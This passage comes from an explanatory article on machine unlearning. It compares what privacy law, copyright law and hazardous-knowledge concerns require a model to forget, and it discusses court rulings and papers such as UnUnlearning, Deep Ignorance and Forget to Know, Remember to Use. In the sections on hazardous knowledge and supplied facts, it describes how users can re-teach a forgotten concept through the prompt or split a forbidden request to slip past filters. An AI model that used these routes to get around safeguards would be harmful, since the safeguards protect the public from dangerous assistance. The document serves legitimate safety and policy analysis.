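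The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that the same information can be personal data about more than one person. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data and could also be the examiner's. That reasoning gives everyone in Camila's family a claim, but it doesn't settle what happens if Xavier wants the model to know who his son is. A regulator would have to weigh the family members' interests.

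Supporting facts have the clearest protection when they reveal something sensitive. In a 2022 case, the court considered a Lithuanian law on declarations of interests that required the name of an official's spouse or partner to be published online. Because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, the court held that the name fell under the GDPR's special protection for sensitive data. The ruling does not extend this protection to everything a relative's details might reveal, and the identity of someone's child is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data.

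Genetic data shows how little control a person has over supporting facts. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that someone could use relatives' genetic information to identify a person in a dataset, even if the relatives never receive the dataset.

### Can forgetting stop at a name?

European law already allows a partial form of forgetting. In 1998, a Spanish newspaper published notices about the auction of a property to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a person can require a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name, even when the page is lawful and stays online. Users can still find the page by searching for something else. According to the EDPB's scraping guidelines, the court later held that a search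 engine's duties for sensitive data cover only its listing of pages in name searches, and apply only after the person concerned makes a request.

Delisting can extend to aliases but covers little else. In guidelines published after *Google Spain*, regulators accepted nicknames and pseudonyms as search terms if people can show that these are linked to their real identity. But if Google delists an article that names Wyatt Ross as Camila Flores's child only for searches on her name, a search for his name can still return it. In an unlearning test, the link from Wyatt to his mother would be the inverse relation, one of the first things most researchers expect a model to lose.

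Blocking only the questions that name Camila may not be enough, even though delisting only affects searches for a person's name. A model produces the answer itself rather than pointing to pages that other people publish. In *Google Spain*, the court was also concerned that a name search gives any user a structured overview of a person's life, using information that would otherwise be very hard to connect. A chatbot can make the same connections in response to a question that contains no name. The court's concern therefore seems to justify removing more from a model than delisting removes from a search engine.

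Still, delisting is a useful precedent for the view that incomplete forgetting can be valuable. It hides a page from the search that an employer or a new neighbour is most likely to run. It would be poor protection against a stalker who already knows Camila's husband and is prepared to search for him.

### Does copyright cover the facts in a book?

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas expressed. In *Feist* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher could copy names and numbers from another company's telephone directory. The publisher of a biography of Camila could object to a model that reproduced the text, but could not insist that the model forget whom she married.

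Tests of forgetting should measure different things for privacy and copyright. A model that still reveals a private fact in different words has failed to protect privacy. Copyright normally allows a model to state a fact from a book in new words, although a close paraphrase of a long passage can infringe. A benchmark that rewards a model for failing every reworded question about a book would therefore reward it for forgetting more than copyright requires.

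Supporting facts matter even less for copyright, because deducing something is not copying it. A reader who works out how a novel ends from a few facts about its plot has not reproduced the author's text. The nearest equivalent to a supporting path is text that prompts the model to produce more of the work. Refusing to print a whole chapter at once is not enough, because a user might get the model to continue it one sentence at a time.

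Courts have disagreed about whether a developer must remove memorised text from a model or only stop the model from producing it. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters. It held that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were copies in their own right. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. If the Munich court is right, filtering the lyrics out of the model's output still leaves an unlawful copy in its parameters.

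American judges have so far paid more attention to what users receive. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and noted that the authors had not alleged that any infringing text reached users. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria relied partly on evidence that Meta's model could not reproduce more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office took a position between these rulings and the Munich one. It considered that a model's parameters could be infringing copies if they contained memorised text, but that safeguards against infringing outputs would help a developer's fair use defence.

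### When do plot facts become expression?

Camila's marriage is a fact if she is a real person, but an author's invention if she is a character in a novel. A US appeals court relied on this distinction in *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), a case about a book of 643 trivia questions on the sitcom *Seinfeld*. The court held that the answers were not facts in the ordinary sense, because the show's writers had made them up, and that the book infringed copyright.

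By that reasoning, a model that can answer thousands of questions about Harry Potter is in a slightly different position from one that can answer thousands about the French Revolution. But the *Seinfeld* case concerned a whole book of questions, and a single answer about where the Dursleys make Harry sleep is very unlikely to infringe. In a 2008 case about an encyclopedia of the Harry Potter books, a New York judge accepted that reference guides to fiction serve a legitimate purpose, but found that this one had copied too much of J. K. Rowling's wording. The amount also matters in privacy, where many weak clues can together identify a person, but in copyright it matters because courts consider how much of the author's work someone took rather than what a reader could deduce from it.

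Summaries raise the same problem. In 1993, a US appeals court found that a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* infringed copyright because its plot summaries were so detailed. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a claim by authors including George R. R. Martin over ChatGPT's outputs, because a jury could reasonably consider its summary of *A Game of Thrones* too similar to the novel. He did not decide whether the summary was fair use.

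US courts can also protect a distinctive character separately from the text. An author cannot own the idea of a boy who goes to wizard school, but may be able to stop someone from selling new stories about Harry Potter. A developer who wants to prevent a model from writing such stories would do better to restrict its output than to remove facts, because the model needs much the same knowledge to write them as to explain who Harry is.

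Copyright law does not entitle authors to the kind of removal that Jia and colleagues discuss, in which a model loses everything it generalised from an author's books. No author owns the usual conventions of fantasy novels, which a model may learn from any one of them.

### What if harmless facts combine into something dangerous?

Removing hazardous knowledge is meant to stop people from using a model to do serious harm, such as building a weapon. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this "content regulation" and distinguishes it from unlearning for privacy, which removes a particular part of the training data. For content regulation, it doesn't matter which document the dangerous knowledge came from, or whether the model recalled it or worked it out. Hazardous knowledge is therefore the strongest case for also removing the facts that imply the target, but it is also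 the hardest, because those facts are often ordinary science.

The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical model that recognises six features of animals. Ears, eyes and a tail make a cat, a cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. If tigers are a forbidden subject, a developer can remove the concept of a tiger, but a user can define it again from the features that remain. Removing "striped" would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras. Removing "tail" instead would leave zebras intact, but the model would no longer understand cats. Every way of blocking the tiger also removes something harmless. Similarly, a model needs much of the same chemistry to help a school student as it would to help someone make a bomb.

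Governments faced this problem long before language models. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional connection that the separate items do not, and that connection itself qualifies for classification. This lets officials restrict a combination that is more dangerous than its parts while leaving the parts unclassified.

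In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the information together without access to secret documents. The government argued that the danger came from bringing the concepts together. A judge blocked publication for about six months, until similar information appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case.

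Classifying a compilation can work because there is a document to restrict. A model contains no such document and combines the facts only when someone asks. Reviewers also could not check every combination in advance, because a thousand harmless facts form 499,500 pairs, and many dangerous combinations would need more than two facts.

The evidence is better for keeping dangerous text out of the training data than for removing its effects afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models knew much less about the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, far more than models treated with existing unlearning methods. By contrast, when Wang, Fan and colleagues used RMU to unlearn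 hazardous knowledge after training, relevant material still appeared in many of the models' reasoning traces.

But filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. The models were also small by current standards, so the gaps in their knowledge are weak evidence about whether a much stronger model could work out the missing material from ordinary biology.

### Should a model use a forgotten fact that someone supplies?

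Shumailov and colleagues expect this problem, which they call "ununlearning", and consider it fundamental. A user can describe the forgotten concept in the prompt, perhaps under a new name, and a capable model will reason about it as if it had never forgotten it. Even a model that never trained on the forbidden material can fail in this way, so better unlearning can't solve the problem. Their paper makes this argument without experiments, but the results of *Deep Ignorance* support its central point.

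A user has to know or find a missing fact before they can supply it, so forgetting still protects against people who don't know what to ask for, as long as the model can't look up the fact for them. Giving the model a web search tool removes much of that protection for anything published online.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what models answer. They acknowledge that filters have limits too, because an adversary can split a forbidden request into permitted parts, and a refusal can reveal to someone that they are on the right track.

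Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), by contrast, want a model to be able to use unlearned information when a user supplies it in the prompt. Their paper, *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, is concerned with material that is "benign but protected", such as a book chapter or a person's own records. If someone pastes in a chapter they have bought and asks for a summary, the model should write a good one even if it has unlearned the book. Likewise, if Camila tells a chatbot about her son and asks for help with a letter to his school, it should be able to use his name.

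The test used TOFU's invented authors and included the answer to each question in the prompt. All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using that answer. On Gemma-2B-IT, a small model from Google, three of the methods reduced performance almost to zero. After unlearning with RMU, the model responded to a question about one author's links to Kuwait by repeating the syllable "den".

Peng and colleagues fixed most of this by adding a third term to the usual objective. Training minimises

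λ_r · (loss on the retain set) − λ_f · (loss on the forget set) + λ_c · (difference from the original model's answers when the prompt contains the fact),

where each λ sets the weight of its term. With the third term added to three of the methods, the average score on questions with the answer supplied rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, where 1 is perfect. Scores on direct questions, without the answer in the prompt, changed by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average, so the models still seemed to have forgotten. Some of this ability is simple copying, since the prompt contains the answer. The experiment doesn't show how well the models could combine a supplied fact with others.

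That combination matters for privacy because a user who already knows about Camila's marriage could mention it in the prompt and let the model complete the deduction. Making the model worse at using facts from the prompt would not help much, because the user could instead ask who Xavier's child is.

The two papers can both be right because they are about different material. Before the fix, RMU scored below 0.05 on questions with the answer supplied. That is a serious defect for a purchased novel, but a developer might want it for weapons knowledge. A developer could in principle apply the third term only to protected but harmless material. However, RMU's low score doesn't show that it would prevent ununlearning, because a model that produces gibberish when a prompt contains a forgotten name may still reason well about the same thing under a different name.

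### Which connections have to go?

In the table, "settled" means legislation or a court ruling supports the entry, though not necessarily in a case about unlearning. "Argued" means researchers or regulators have proposed it, or courts have yet to decide it. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the law or evidence above but does not appear in any of these sources.

| Kind of connection | Privacy | Copyright | Hazardous knowledge |
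|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases and rewordings | Count as personal data if they identify the person (settled) | Copied text can infringe, but the same fact in fresh words can stay (settled) | Should go, because a new name doesn't reduce the danger (argued) |
| Supporting facts | Have special protection if they reveal a sensitive trait (settled). May be the person's data even when they concern a relative (argued). Should go if a likely attacker could use them (inferred) | Can stay, because deduction is not copying (inferred) | Often have to stay, because harmless uses depend on them (argued) |
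| Consequences | Can go if they are also about the person and a ground for erasure applies (settled) | Single plot facts can usually stay (inferred). Very detailed summaries can infringe in a book (settled in the US) and perhaps in a chatbot's answer (argued) | Should go if they would help someone to cause serious harm (inferred) |
| The forgotten fact, supplied by a user | The model should be able to use it (argued) | The model should be able to use it (argued) | The model should not help, even if it has truly forgotten (argued) |
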